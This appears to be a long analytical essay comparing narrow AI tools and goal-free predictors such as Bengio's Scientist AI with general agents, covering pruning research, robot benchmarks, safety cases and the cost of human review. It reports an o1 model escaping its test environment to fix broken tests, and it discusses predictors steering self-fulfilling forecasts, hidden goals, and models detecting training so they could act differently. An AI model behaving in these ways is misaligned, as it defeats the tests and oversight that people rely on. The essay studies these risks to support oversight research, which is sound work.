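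In a small version with three switches and nine data digits, the first switch controls the first three digits, the second the next three, and the third the last three. If the data are 101 100 111, turning on only the first switch gives two 1s, so the answer is "even". Turning on only the second gives one 1, and only the third gives three, so both answers are "odd". Turning on all three gives six 1s, so the answer is "even". A solver that already has the three separate answers can get this last one without counting again, because an even number and two odd numbers add up to an even number.

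The main experiment had four switches, each controlling four of 64 data digits, so the hard task, with every switch on, depended on 16 digits. A learner gets almost no benefit from finding only some of them, since someone who knows 15 of the 16 will still be right only half the time. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the hard task and the four easy tasks that have one switch on, so four fifths of the training was on easy tasks. Of these networks, 27 learned the hard task within two billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

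A likely explanation is that a network trained on the mixture works out the four easy answers in its first layer and combines them in its second. Networks with one hidden layer, which have no second layer to combine the answers, learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. But 19 is far more than none, so the easy tasks must also help in some other way.

A leader's narrow product may therefore need broader training than its job suggests, though how much broader is less clear. In the puzzle, the extra training covered four prerequisite tasks, and a developer who knew the prerequisites for a real job could add just those. Nobody has such a list for, say, reading contracts, and training on general text is an easy way to include prerequisites without knowing what they are. Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection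 of text.

### Cutting a general model down

Deleting neurons from a general model to make it narrow can damage the skill a developer wants to keep, because skills don't always have their own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of the puzzle, each with three easy tasks and a hard one that combined them. When they pruned the networks to keep only the first family's hard task, accuracy on that task fell quickly, because the neurons it depended on were spread through the network. One explanation is that training rewards right answers whether or not skills use separate neurons. Another, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks need to represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons.

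After 1,000 more steps of training on the wanted task, too few to learn it from scratch, the pruned networks recovered much of their accuracy. The researchers could often recover part of the unwanted skill too. How much came back depended on the network's random starting values, and in some networks pruning removed the skill for good. An auditor checking a supposedly narrow model should therefore test it on a forbidden task both before and after briefly retraining it on that task.

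One remedy worked well on these small networks. While training on the wanted task, the researchers added a penalty to the error:

error + λ × (sum over all neurons of the size of each neuron's weights)

The size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This penalty, called a group lasso, pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron to zero together instead of making every weight a little smaller. After 10,000 steps, the networks could do the wanted task with fewer neurons, and the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

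The first test on more natural data used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the even digits as the narrow domain. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and classified all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. Each narrow network had to reach 97% on the even digits with as few neurons and training examples as possible. Pruning the general network beat both distillation and training from scratch, and was the only one of the three methods that could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

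The second test was predicting the next piece of text in Python programs. The researchers pruned a Llama model with one billion weights and gave it recovery training on Python. For a given final size and amount of data, the pruned model made much better predictions than models trained from scratch or distilled from a Llama with eight billion weights. The comparison doesn't count the resources used to train Llama originally, so pruning is the more efficient option only for someone who already has a general model.

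The researchers also tried deleting parts of the Llama model at random. After a moderate amount of recovery training, this worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. Apparently the model had no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that the gradient estimate could find. If Python ability survives random deletion, other skills may too, which would make it harder to narrow a model by pruning. Michaud and colleagues did not test their pruned digit and language models outside the chosen domains. The experiments are therefore good evidence that pruning makes a model smaller, but only the small puzzle networks provide evidence that it can make one narrow. More sophisticated pruning might do better, and the researchers say they probably did not get the best possible results from any of their language models.

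A narrow model might never be as strong as a general one if the general model's ability comes from a single general method of reasoning. If that ability is instead a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to extract the useful ones.

### Robot control

Robot control offers some of the most direct comparisons between specialists and general models. The standard specialist is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest such model on 10 November and called it the company's most capable. In tests on more than 200 tasks, its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of the earlier model, depending on the type of task. The Chinese outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%,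 and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but this was a proof of concept, and the company did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96% applies to single brackets, a station that handles 1,000 in a shift would make 40 mistakes. Jeff Cardenas, who runs the robot's maker, Apptronik, said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line (宋, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026).

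This specialist builds on Gemini, Google's general model. Introducing an earlier version, Gemini Robotics 1.5, Parada (2025) described the whole family as a way of bringing Gemini's understanding into the physical world. The specialist therefore supports the case for deriving narrow models from a general one, but provides little evidence of what a developer could do without one.

General models can also control robots directly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test from late November in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and then tried each task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded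 every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Yet across all the models, only five dishes in 90 attempts ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Astra's 61% cannot be compared with the 96% at Mercedes, because the tasks were different and Astra's robot was simulated. Preparation is easier to compare. The general models had five practice attempts per task, while the specialist had weeks of extra training.

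In October, a simulated test called RoboColiseum compared general models with specialists. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the general models were far ahead at following instructions and understanding space, but that all four general models fell behind a specialist called Paimon on complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until it was given a hint to hold it by the handles.

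By late November, general models had moved ahead overall. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many robot benchmarks into one index. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rank first and second, above every dedicated robot model. Playground estimates that the leader's odds of beating the best model of October 2024 have doubled about every five weeks since September, compared with about every five months over the previous two years. Dedicated models are still improving at roughly the slower rate.

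The general models may have won partly because of special training, not generality alone. A language model controls a robot by writing code, so its robot skill should follow its coding skill, and for most models it does. Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which on this index multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by about nine. Playground believes that the laboratories have been fine-tuning their models for robots, but its data cannot confirm this. If so, part of the advantage comes from training that a leader could also give to a narrow model.

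General models are also slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the top language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. Nearly all of that goes to failed attempts. A single attempt takes three minutes and costs about $11.50, so a model that almost never failed would cut the cost per success almost tenfold, even if it ran no faster. Playground projects that this will happen within a year if the pace of improvement since September holds. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* adds that language models pause for a long time between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where a mistake could injure someone.

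Performance also depends on how the model connects to the robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When the model controlled the movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. When it could only choose from ready-made movements described in words, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test. Earlier, Anthropic's researchers found that general models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. A leader who wants to withhold general agents can naturally divide such a system between its two parts. They can keep the narrow controller and replace the general model above it with a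 person or a fixed program, although the system would be much less flexible.

### Specialists that share a general model

Outside robotics, some of the most encouraging results for specialists come from Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*. They built teams in which each member could do only part of a job, for example because it had a single tool or could write only short answers. An auction assigned each step of the work, with no manager involved. Every member that rated itself relevant to the step made a bid, and the highest bidder acted and paid its bid to whoever had acted before. For example, if one member pays 2 to look up a company filing, and a second pays the first 3 to calculate the answer and earns 10 for getting it right, the first makes a profit of 1 and the second makes 7. The system removed members that ran out of money and made altered copies of the rich ones.

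These teams, in which each specialist had one of four tools, averaged 52.5% on a benchmark of financial research questions, and their best run reached 65%. A single agent with all four tools scored 45%. Qi and colleagues then added such a generalist to the market to see whether it would drive the specialists out. The system made a few copies of it early on, but soon only one was left, while groups of specialists grew to between five and eight members. Qi and colleagues explain that the specialists developed precise instructions for their own part of the work, while the generalist collected broad instructions that were not very good for any part.

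The teams did not always do better. On a set of mathematics problems, their best run scored 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for the single agent, but their average was 43.9%. Dividing up the work also does not help by itself. On a problem of minimizing the cost of moving data between computers, a team without the market got the cost no lower than 999, while a single coding agent reached 930 and the best team reached 657.

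But every specialist on a team was the same general language model with different instructions, and so was the generalist they outcompeted. The experiment is good evidence that narrow instructions can beat broad ones, but not that a model with knowledge only of finance could do the same work. A leader that refused to build general models could not have built these teams.

One of the other tests, a chip-design task, did include a real specialist. The goal was to arrange a neural network's calculations on a chip to minimise energy use multiplied by running time, so lower scores are better. DOSA, a method designed for this problem in 2023, scored 80.2 on average. A single general agent scored 43.1, and the team scored 39.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing the specialised method with a general model, and only a little from dividing the work. But DOSA is three years older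 than the experiment, and a newer specialist might have done better.

### Preferring narrow tools in public services

A narrow tool can be the better choice even if it is less capable, because people can check it. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. They propose that public bodies prefer a narrow tool wherever one can solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. A body that chooses a general model instead should record why no narrow tool would do. They also want police forces to pause their use of general models until researchers can measure how such models behave in police work.

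Their reasoning starts from how developers build narrow tools. To train a model that estimates whether someone will reoffend, a developer has to define a correct answer and collect examples of it. The developer can then measure the error rate and compare it between ethnic groups with little extra work. The developer can also vary the inputs to find out which of them led to a particular score. A general model that summarises a case file has no single correct output to measure against. It can also produce a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

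This affects how useful a human approval step is. An officer who receives a risk score with a known error rate can combine it with information the tool lacked before deciding, but one who receives a written summary can notice a missing fact only by reading the whole file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation cannot get the full labour saving and keep meaningful oversight. This seems too strong where checking is much easier than doing, as with a calculation or a quotation that someone can look up, but it fits many of the analytical jobs they have in mind.

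They concede that narrow AI has had serious failures in criminal justice, and that public bodies will often find no viable narrow tool because the data do not exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much. They even count the difficulty of building narrow tools as a safeguard, since it keeps the number of systems low enough for regulators to follow. The same difficulty is a serious weakness for a leader trying to remove the demand for agents, because its customers must wait for a new product when they have a new task, while a rival's customers can write a paragraph of instructions for a general model.

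The rule also depends on what counts as narrow. Relins and Birks argue that a system should be classified by its underlying model, however limited the product looks, and that one general model in a chain of programs makes the whole chain general-purpose. By this standard, the financial specialists in the auction experiment are general-purpose AI, and so is a pruned Llama unless someone shows that it has lost its other skills. A distilled student is harder to classify because it contains no part of its teacher.

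### Where a narrow model can compete

A narrow model needs a lot of data from its own domain. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that someone operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times for each task, and a model learns from the recordings. With enough recordings, robots learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, which the roboticist had thought would require a sense of touch. Collecting that many recordings is practical for a task that thousands of factories share, but not for one that comes up twice a year. As the parity puzzle shows, the data may also have to cover simpler skills that the final product will never use on their own.

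A developer also needs a clear measure of success to train a narrow model towards. Such a measure does not give narrow models an advantage, though. In the chip-design task, anyone could calculate a design's score, which also helped the general agent because it could try a design, check the score and try again.

Narrow models compare best with general ones when the task needs little knowledge from outside its domain. Predicting weather from weather records meets this condition, driving mostly does, and picking brackets in a fixed order nearly does. Loading the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen at someone's spoken request requires broader knowledge, as does summarising a witness statement, which may mention anything.

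Where a narrow model meets these conditions, it can win on price even if a general model is as good. Toropov's robot cost about $5 per attempt in computation. A purpose-built model that cost $200,000 to develop and almost nothing to run would pay for itself after 40,000 attempts, which a factory making 1,000 a day would reach in 40 days. A household that does the task once a day would need 110 years, so the developer would have to sell the same skill to many households. If general models became ten times cheaper to run, the factory would need 400 days. Narrow models therefore keep their price advantage longest in tasks that are repeated very many times. A leader that sold only narrow models would have little to offer for the many jobs that are each too rare or too varied to justify a model of their own.

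## Building a general predictor that has no goals

A non-agentic predictor could do many of the jobs that do not suit narrow models, because its knowledge need not be limited to one domain. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues described without equations in 2025. In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues followed it with a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

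The premise, stated in the overview *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared such a system to a very good simulator of the laws of physics, which would be informative without favouring any outcome.

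### How the predictor learns

The predictor takes a statement y and some context x, both in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and returns a probability. The target is the Bayesian posterior. This is the probability someone would reach by starting from a broad set of theories, giving simpler ones more weight, and then updating correctly on all the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a model of the whole world, so a neural network Q learns to approximate it:

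Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, training data)

Before training, a program rewrites every source so that each record is true, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. If a flat-earth website makes a claim about gravity, the program records that the website made the claim on a certain date. It records only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems as facts, and treats even the claims in a scientific paper as things that somebody wrote.

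The predictor then learns to explain these records. An ordinary language model improves its score by predicting what people write, including their mistakes and lies, whereas Scientist AI has to work out why they wrote it. A component called the Explainer proposes possible reasons, and when someone has claimed X, one of those reasons must be that X is true.

Suppose a company's website states that a new drug relieves migraine. The predictor starts with a 10% probability that the drug works. It assigns a 95% probability to the company making the claim if the drug works and 60% if it doesn't. The claim therefore raises the probability that the drug works only to 0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60), or about 15%. The data also include a trial result that would occur 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% if it doesn't, which raises the probability to 74%. A user can ask whether the company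 would say the drug works or whether the drug actually works, and get different answers. A model that has only learned to continue the website's text is good at predicting what the company would say.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that it scores the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, not on what happens after people use its answers. This rules out rewarding answers because users like them. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best, since that could favour a version that makes the world easier to forecast. The predictor may still learn to predict consequences, such as the effect of a tax. Developers may also record what happened after a release and train a later model on it. An earlier model could therefore influence a later model's data, but training never rewards a model for its effects.

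A separate scaffold that people can inspect should handle any actions. The scaffold can run searches, call other programs and select which answers to release. It also screens answers for harm by using the predictor to estimate how much releasing each one would raise the risk compared with giving no answer. This puts the system's goals in code that an auditor can read.

### A forecast that changes the outcome

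Some forecasts affect the events they describe. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a bank is to collapse this month and publishes the answer. If the forecast is below 20%, depositors ignore it and the chance of collapse is 2%. If it is 20% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. A published forecast q is consistent if the predictor would still give it after taking its publication into account:

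q = Q(collapse | situation, do(publish q))

The "do" means the predictor treats publication as an outside action. Otherwise it might take a high forecast as evidence that the bank was already in trouble. Both 2% and 99% satisfy the equation.

If developers trained a system on the accuracy of its published forecasts, it would score better by announcing a 99% chance of collapse than a 2% chance. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for 99% and 0.0196 for 2%. The system would learn to cause the collapse because a near-certain collapse is easier to forecast than a slightly doubtful survival. Consequence invariance removes the reward for causing it.

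But it does not choose between the two forecasts, so the scaffold has to do that with a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The harm check would also block the 99% forecast here. Bengio and colleagues measure harm by the change in the logarithm of the odds. Publishing the forecast would move the odds of collapse from 1:49 to 99:1, a change of about 8.5 on that measure.

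Other forecasts have no consistent value. Suppose forecasting at least a 50% chance of a grain shortage makes farmers plant more and cuts the chance to 10%, while any lower forecast leaves it at 80%. Any number the scaffold publishes will then be wrong. Under the safety case, it would choose roughly the number with the smallest error, which is just under 50% and about 30 points too low. In the 2025 proposal, the predictor could instead answer as if it did not exist. That works for the bank, where the answer would be 2%, but for the shortage it would be 80%, which would be 70 points too high once farmers read it.

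### The safety argument

A predictor that matched the posterior exactly could not choose its answers strategically. Real training does not achieve an exact match, so the safety case depends on showing that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is accurate about most things but dangerous.

The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor would have to approve perhaps 100 harmful messages to each, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of equally accurate predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

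The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R should be small because coordinated errors are rare, and C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards harmful predictors. The inequality is simple arithmetic once C exists, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

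They also say that the chatbot figure is only illustrative, since the theorem does not assume independent errors. Errors in a neural network may well have a common cause. A predictor that misunderstood how slow manipulation works could make all 10,000 errors. If one in a million predictors in a band had that flaw, R would be at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and training that made the flaw 100,000 times more common would raise the limit to 10%. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by searching a band and finding many dangerous predictors, but a search that found none would not prove the claim.

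The argument for a small C depends on consequence invariance, which is formally defined using futures that the predictor has no grounds to tell apart, such as heads and tails on a future coin toss. If someone swaps the labels on such futures, training must treat the relabelled predictor just as it treated the original. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves randomly left or right along a number line, where published forecasts shift the odds. A predictor that steered the marker to +5 would push right from both +3 and −3. Swapping left and right would turn it into one that steered to −5, so a predictor that the swap leaves unchanged can't steer to either. It could still steer to 0, which the swap doesn't move. The protection is therefore incomplete even in this simple case, and Bengio and colleagues say the property is hard to certify from a system's behaviour.

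The case also depends on many acceptable answers not adding up to an unacceptable risk. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, and these increases added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. A one-in-a-million harm would then have a chance of about 2%. The scaffold would need to limit total risk as well as the risk from each answer. Finally, the case requires that the training data contain enough evidence about the hazard and that nobody selected the data to steer the predictor.

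The paper does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, hostile questions, groups of predictors that interact, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. These exclusions matter for a leader deciding what to sell, because a single wrong answer about whether a pathogen is dangerous could do great harm without any coordination, and the shop-running scaffold described earlier would be an agent even if its predictor were perfectly honest.

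### Whether a predictor can avoid being an agent

Critics object that the line between predictors and agents is too sharp. Bengio and colleagues count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning, but they don't count an unbiased classifier as goal-directed. Yet a classifier could grade chess moves by quality, and always playing its top-graded move would turn it into a chess program without changing anything inside the model.

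A more useful test is whether a system's answers depend on how people will respond to them. An agent that wants a company to buy a product will say different things to a trusting manager and a suspicious one. An honest predictor gives both the same probability that the product works, unless the managers' responses would affect whether it works. By this test, agency is a matter of degree. Training a system for years on a company's share price would strongly favour answers that influence people, while training on fixed records would favour them much less. The chess example shows that people can use a predictor as part of an agent, but not that both kinds of training are equally likely to produce hidden goals.

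*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. But OpenAI trained o1 partly with reinforcement learning, so the example supports LawZero's account of where unwanted goals come from at least as much as it counts against a predictor trained differently.

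The problem of plans is harder to answer. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal, points out that a plan for curing cancer could include building an agent, much as Armstrong did about tools. Scientist AI only estimates the probability that a given plan would work, so something else has to propose the plans. If a scaffold generates a million plans and picks the one most likely to succeed, the choice favours whatever works, just as it would in an agent. The user can at least ask the predictor whether the plan involves building an agent or what harm it might do. If the predictor is honest, its answer will not be an attempt to get the plan approved, but the user still has to know which questions to ask.

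### Whether the method would work at scale

The same critic argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. If people who take vitamins live longer, the vitamins may help, or healthy people may be more likely to take them. More records of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. A commenter replied that causes usually come before effects and that what people say about causes is mostly right. The critic answered that learning this way would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

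A better reply is that records of experiments contain evidence about causes. If a trial assigned vitamins by coin toss, its measurements are evidence of the vitamins' effects even for a reader who did not run it. Scientist AI could learn from every experiment in its data, but somebody would have to run any new ones.

Another concern is that the meaning of the predictor's hidden variables might drift. Bengio gave this answer when an audience member asked which part would be hardest. For example, "X is true" might come to mean "experts would say that X is true". The two differ only where experts are wrong, which is where an independent predictor would be most useful and where its errors would be hardest to notice. Bengio and colleagues propose testing for drift with paraphrases, contradictions and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or a fact.

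In his talk, Bengio says that with enough data and computation, people should be able to trust the predictor when it is confident, but it might still answer "unknown" to a question it could have answered. Since most questions have no certain answer, he suggests asking whether the probability of an event lies in a given range, for example between 0.90 and 0.95. Given the data, a statement about that range is definitely true or false, even when nobody can be sure about the event. A leading developer could sell such a system more safely than one that gives confident answers without good grounds. But if it answered "unknown" too often, customers would have little reason to prefer it to an agent.

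The method's guarantees of accuracy apply only as data and computation grow without limit. The 2025 proposal compares training to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where each mountain is a group of good theories. Training can never guarantee that the system has found every group, but the developers can at least give it every theory that humans have already proposed.

### The argument that agents learn better

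The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the broadest case against this kind of system in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern makes the familiar argument that people want things done and will pay for agents that do them, but also the less familiar one that agents will be better at answering questions, because they can choose what to learn from and how to think about it.

While answering, a network can choose which parts of the input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from and how much to change after each one. It can also request new examples where it is most uncertain, help design its successor, or run experiments. Gwern cites research in which each kind of choice improved results.

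A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 at which the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". With random examples, it needs on the order of 100 to locate the point to within 0.01. If it can choose, it can ask about the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which takes only seven questions. Locating the point to within 0.0001 takes about 10,000 random examples or 14 chosen ones. Real problems are rarely this simple, but learning from a fixed dataset can be very inefficient for the same reason.

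Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to about professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never came up in the human games. Gwern writes that a tool, by contrast, "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset". If that dataset is a collection of random arm movements, it may not contain one successful grip for a robot to learn from. The robot can make progress if it instead tries its best current movement and adjusts it.

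Gwern also gives a short proof that agents never perform worse than tools. An agent can always choose not to act and do as well as a tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The proof considers only performance. If an agent has goals of its own, its greater ability may not benefit its user.

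Gwern uses "agent" so broadly that much of the argument is compatible with Scientist AI. Giving some words in a question more weight than others is an action in this sense, and every modern language model does it without needing any preference about the outside world. The Explainer also chooses what to compute when it selects which explanations to consider. Bengio and colleagues even allow a learned component to choose searches and other tool calls, provided that its success is measured by better agreement with the posterior and not by some effect on the world. An ordinary program could also find the statements that the predictor is least sure about and send them to a laboratory.

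The remaining disagreement is about new data. More computation brings the predictor closer to the posterior, the best conclusion anyone could draw from the data it has, but only new data can bring the posterior closer to the truth. An agent can gather its own data continuously, whereas Scientist AI has to wait for people or a scaffold to gather data and for developers to train a new version. The delay may matter little where existing records are rich, but it could matter a great deal in robotics or a fast-moving cyberattack.

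### What reinforcement learning has added since 2024

Most of the research in Gwern's essay dates from 2015 to 2019. Language models trained by prediction later seemed to count against its argument, because they gained very broad knowledge from text they had not selected.

The evidence shifted towards Gwern's view in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a fairly clean comparison. It took a model that had learned only by prediction and rewarded it mainly for reaching correct final answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Other leading developers adopted similar training, and many now also train their models on long tasks that involve using a computer.

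It is less clear how much new ability reinforcement learning added at first. Researchers at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that models without this training solved at least as many problems as the trained versions when both had many attempts at each one. The training seemed mainly to help those models find on the first attempt an answer they could already have reached eventually. A predictor could recover some of that benefit by generating and checking many candidate answers, but this would take more computation. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, so the finding may not hold for current models.

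Some of this training is also compatible with consequence invariance. A reward for a correct proof depends on the proof, not on what happens after someone publishes it. The 2025 proposal would itself train networks to produce explanations in proportion to a reward for how well each one fits, which is close to reinforcement learning. Scientist AI could therefore in principle keep much of the improvement in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers.

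A predictor meant to have no goals could not keep the training that rewards a model for what it achieves over a long task in the world, which is also what makes a model useful as an agent. Gwern's prediction that agents would outperform tools has therefore held up well for systems that do things. It is still unclear whether agents also know more, because the models that lead on factual and scientific questions combine training by prediction with reinforcement learning, and nobody can tell from their scores how much each contributed. Researchers could test this directly by training a predictor and an agent with equal computation and comparing their answers to the same questions. They would also have to compare the two systems' safety at equal ability, since a predictor that learned less efficiently would need more computation to catch up, and that might give hidden goals more opportunity to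 form.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero launched in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). By January 2026, its research had made Bengio more optimistic about AI safety by "a big margin", as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. That research was mostly theoretical. The July safety case contains no experiments, and it lists requirements for contextualization without providing a working program.

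As of late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page included an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed the models' internal calculations while they read one sentence, either by switching parts off or by adding random noise, and then asked which sentence had been affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers also switch parts off during training, so a model might be able to recognise that it is being trained and behave differently. This is a reason to worry about ordinary models, but it isn't evidence of how well Scientist AI would perform.

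Building the full predictor could be expensive because developers would have to train a new model from the beginning on rewritten data. Under the safety case, they cannot start from an existing language model, which may already have picked up human goals. Although Bengio said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data, those changes affect the whole of training.

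LawZero's cheaper, short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing model to work out what could go wrong with a request, then use it to screen agents' actions. Even *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* supports building this. However, the safety case does not cover a predictor made this way, so the version LawZero could deliver soonest has the weakest guarantee. The 2025 proposal also requires the screening model to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A small organisation would struggle to match the best commercial agents, while a leader with more computing power would find it easier.

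LawZero intends to go beyond predictors. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the safety case, describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". A leader that sold Scientist AI and permanently refused to build agents would therefore follow a stricter policy than Scientist AI's inventors. Their work fits better with delaying agents than with never building them, although any later agents would need their own safety case.

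Building a general predictor also makes the stability claim harder to defend. A better predictor makes bounded systems more valuable, but it can also make agents that contain it more valuable. If it raised the value of bounded systems from 90 to 95 and that of agents from 100 to 107, the advantage of agents over bounded systems would grow from 10 to 12.

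## Estimating what it costs the economy to do without agents

A leader that sells only bounded systems gives up whatever agents would have added to economic output. Part of that loss comes from waiting for people. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains this with Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. As some steps of a process get faster, the steps that stay slow take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the rest can make the program at most twice as fast.

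### The cost of a human approval step

Suppose a job takes ten hours, including two in which a person reviews the result. If AI does the other eight hours of work 10 times faster, the job takes 2.8 hours, which is 3.6 times faster than before. If AI does that work 100 times faster, the job takes 2.08 hours, which is only 4.8 times faster. An agent that also does the review would be 10 or 100 times faster. In general,

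speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

where h is the share of the original time that people still spend and k is how much faster AI does the rest. With h at 0.2, the speed-up can never reach 5. The agent's lead over the reviewed system therefore grows as AI improves. It is nearly three times as fast when k is 10, and 21 times as fast when k is 100.

Delay matters a great deal in trading but less in most other work, because a firm can have many people reviewing different jobs at once. The cost of the reviewers' time then limits output. A worker who spends two hours on a job that used to take ten can complete five times as many jobs, however fast the AI is. An agent could do far more, but a fivefold rise in output per worker would still transform an economy.

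Review also prevents errors, which can make it worth the time. Suppose 5% of jobs contain a serious error, and a human reviewer catches 80% of these errors while an agent checking its own work catches 50%. Human review then prevents 15 more errors in every 1,000 jobs and adds about two hours to each job, so it is worthwhile if the harm from an error is equivalent to losing more than about 130 hours of work. A serious error in a bridge design would easily exceed that threshold, but one in an internal newsletter wouldn't. If better agents made serious errors in only 1% of jobs, the threshold would rise to about 660 hours.

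Reviewers can introduce errors too. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first the humans improved on the programs' moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Suppose the reviewer in the example above also spoils 1% of good results. When 5% of jobs contain an error, human review still prevents more errors than it adds. When only 1% do, it prevents three more errors per 1,000 jobs than the agent's own check would, but adds ten. An approval step can therefore stop improving quality, although a leader might keep it to guard against deliberate misbehavior by the agent.

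### An economy with tools and an economy with agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, estimates how much faster the output of the whole economy would grow with agents than with tools alone. It compares two extreme cases. In one, AI only assists people. In the other, AI agents can safely do any job at least as well as a person.

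Output (Y) depends on physical capital such as machines and buildings (K), the number of human workers (L) and the level of technology (A). The two cases have different production functions:

Tools: Y = K<sup>0.35</sup> × (A × L)<sup>0.65</sup>

Agents: Y = K<sup>0.35</sup> × (A × (L + ωN))<sup>0.65</sup>

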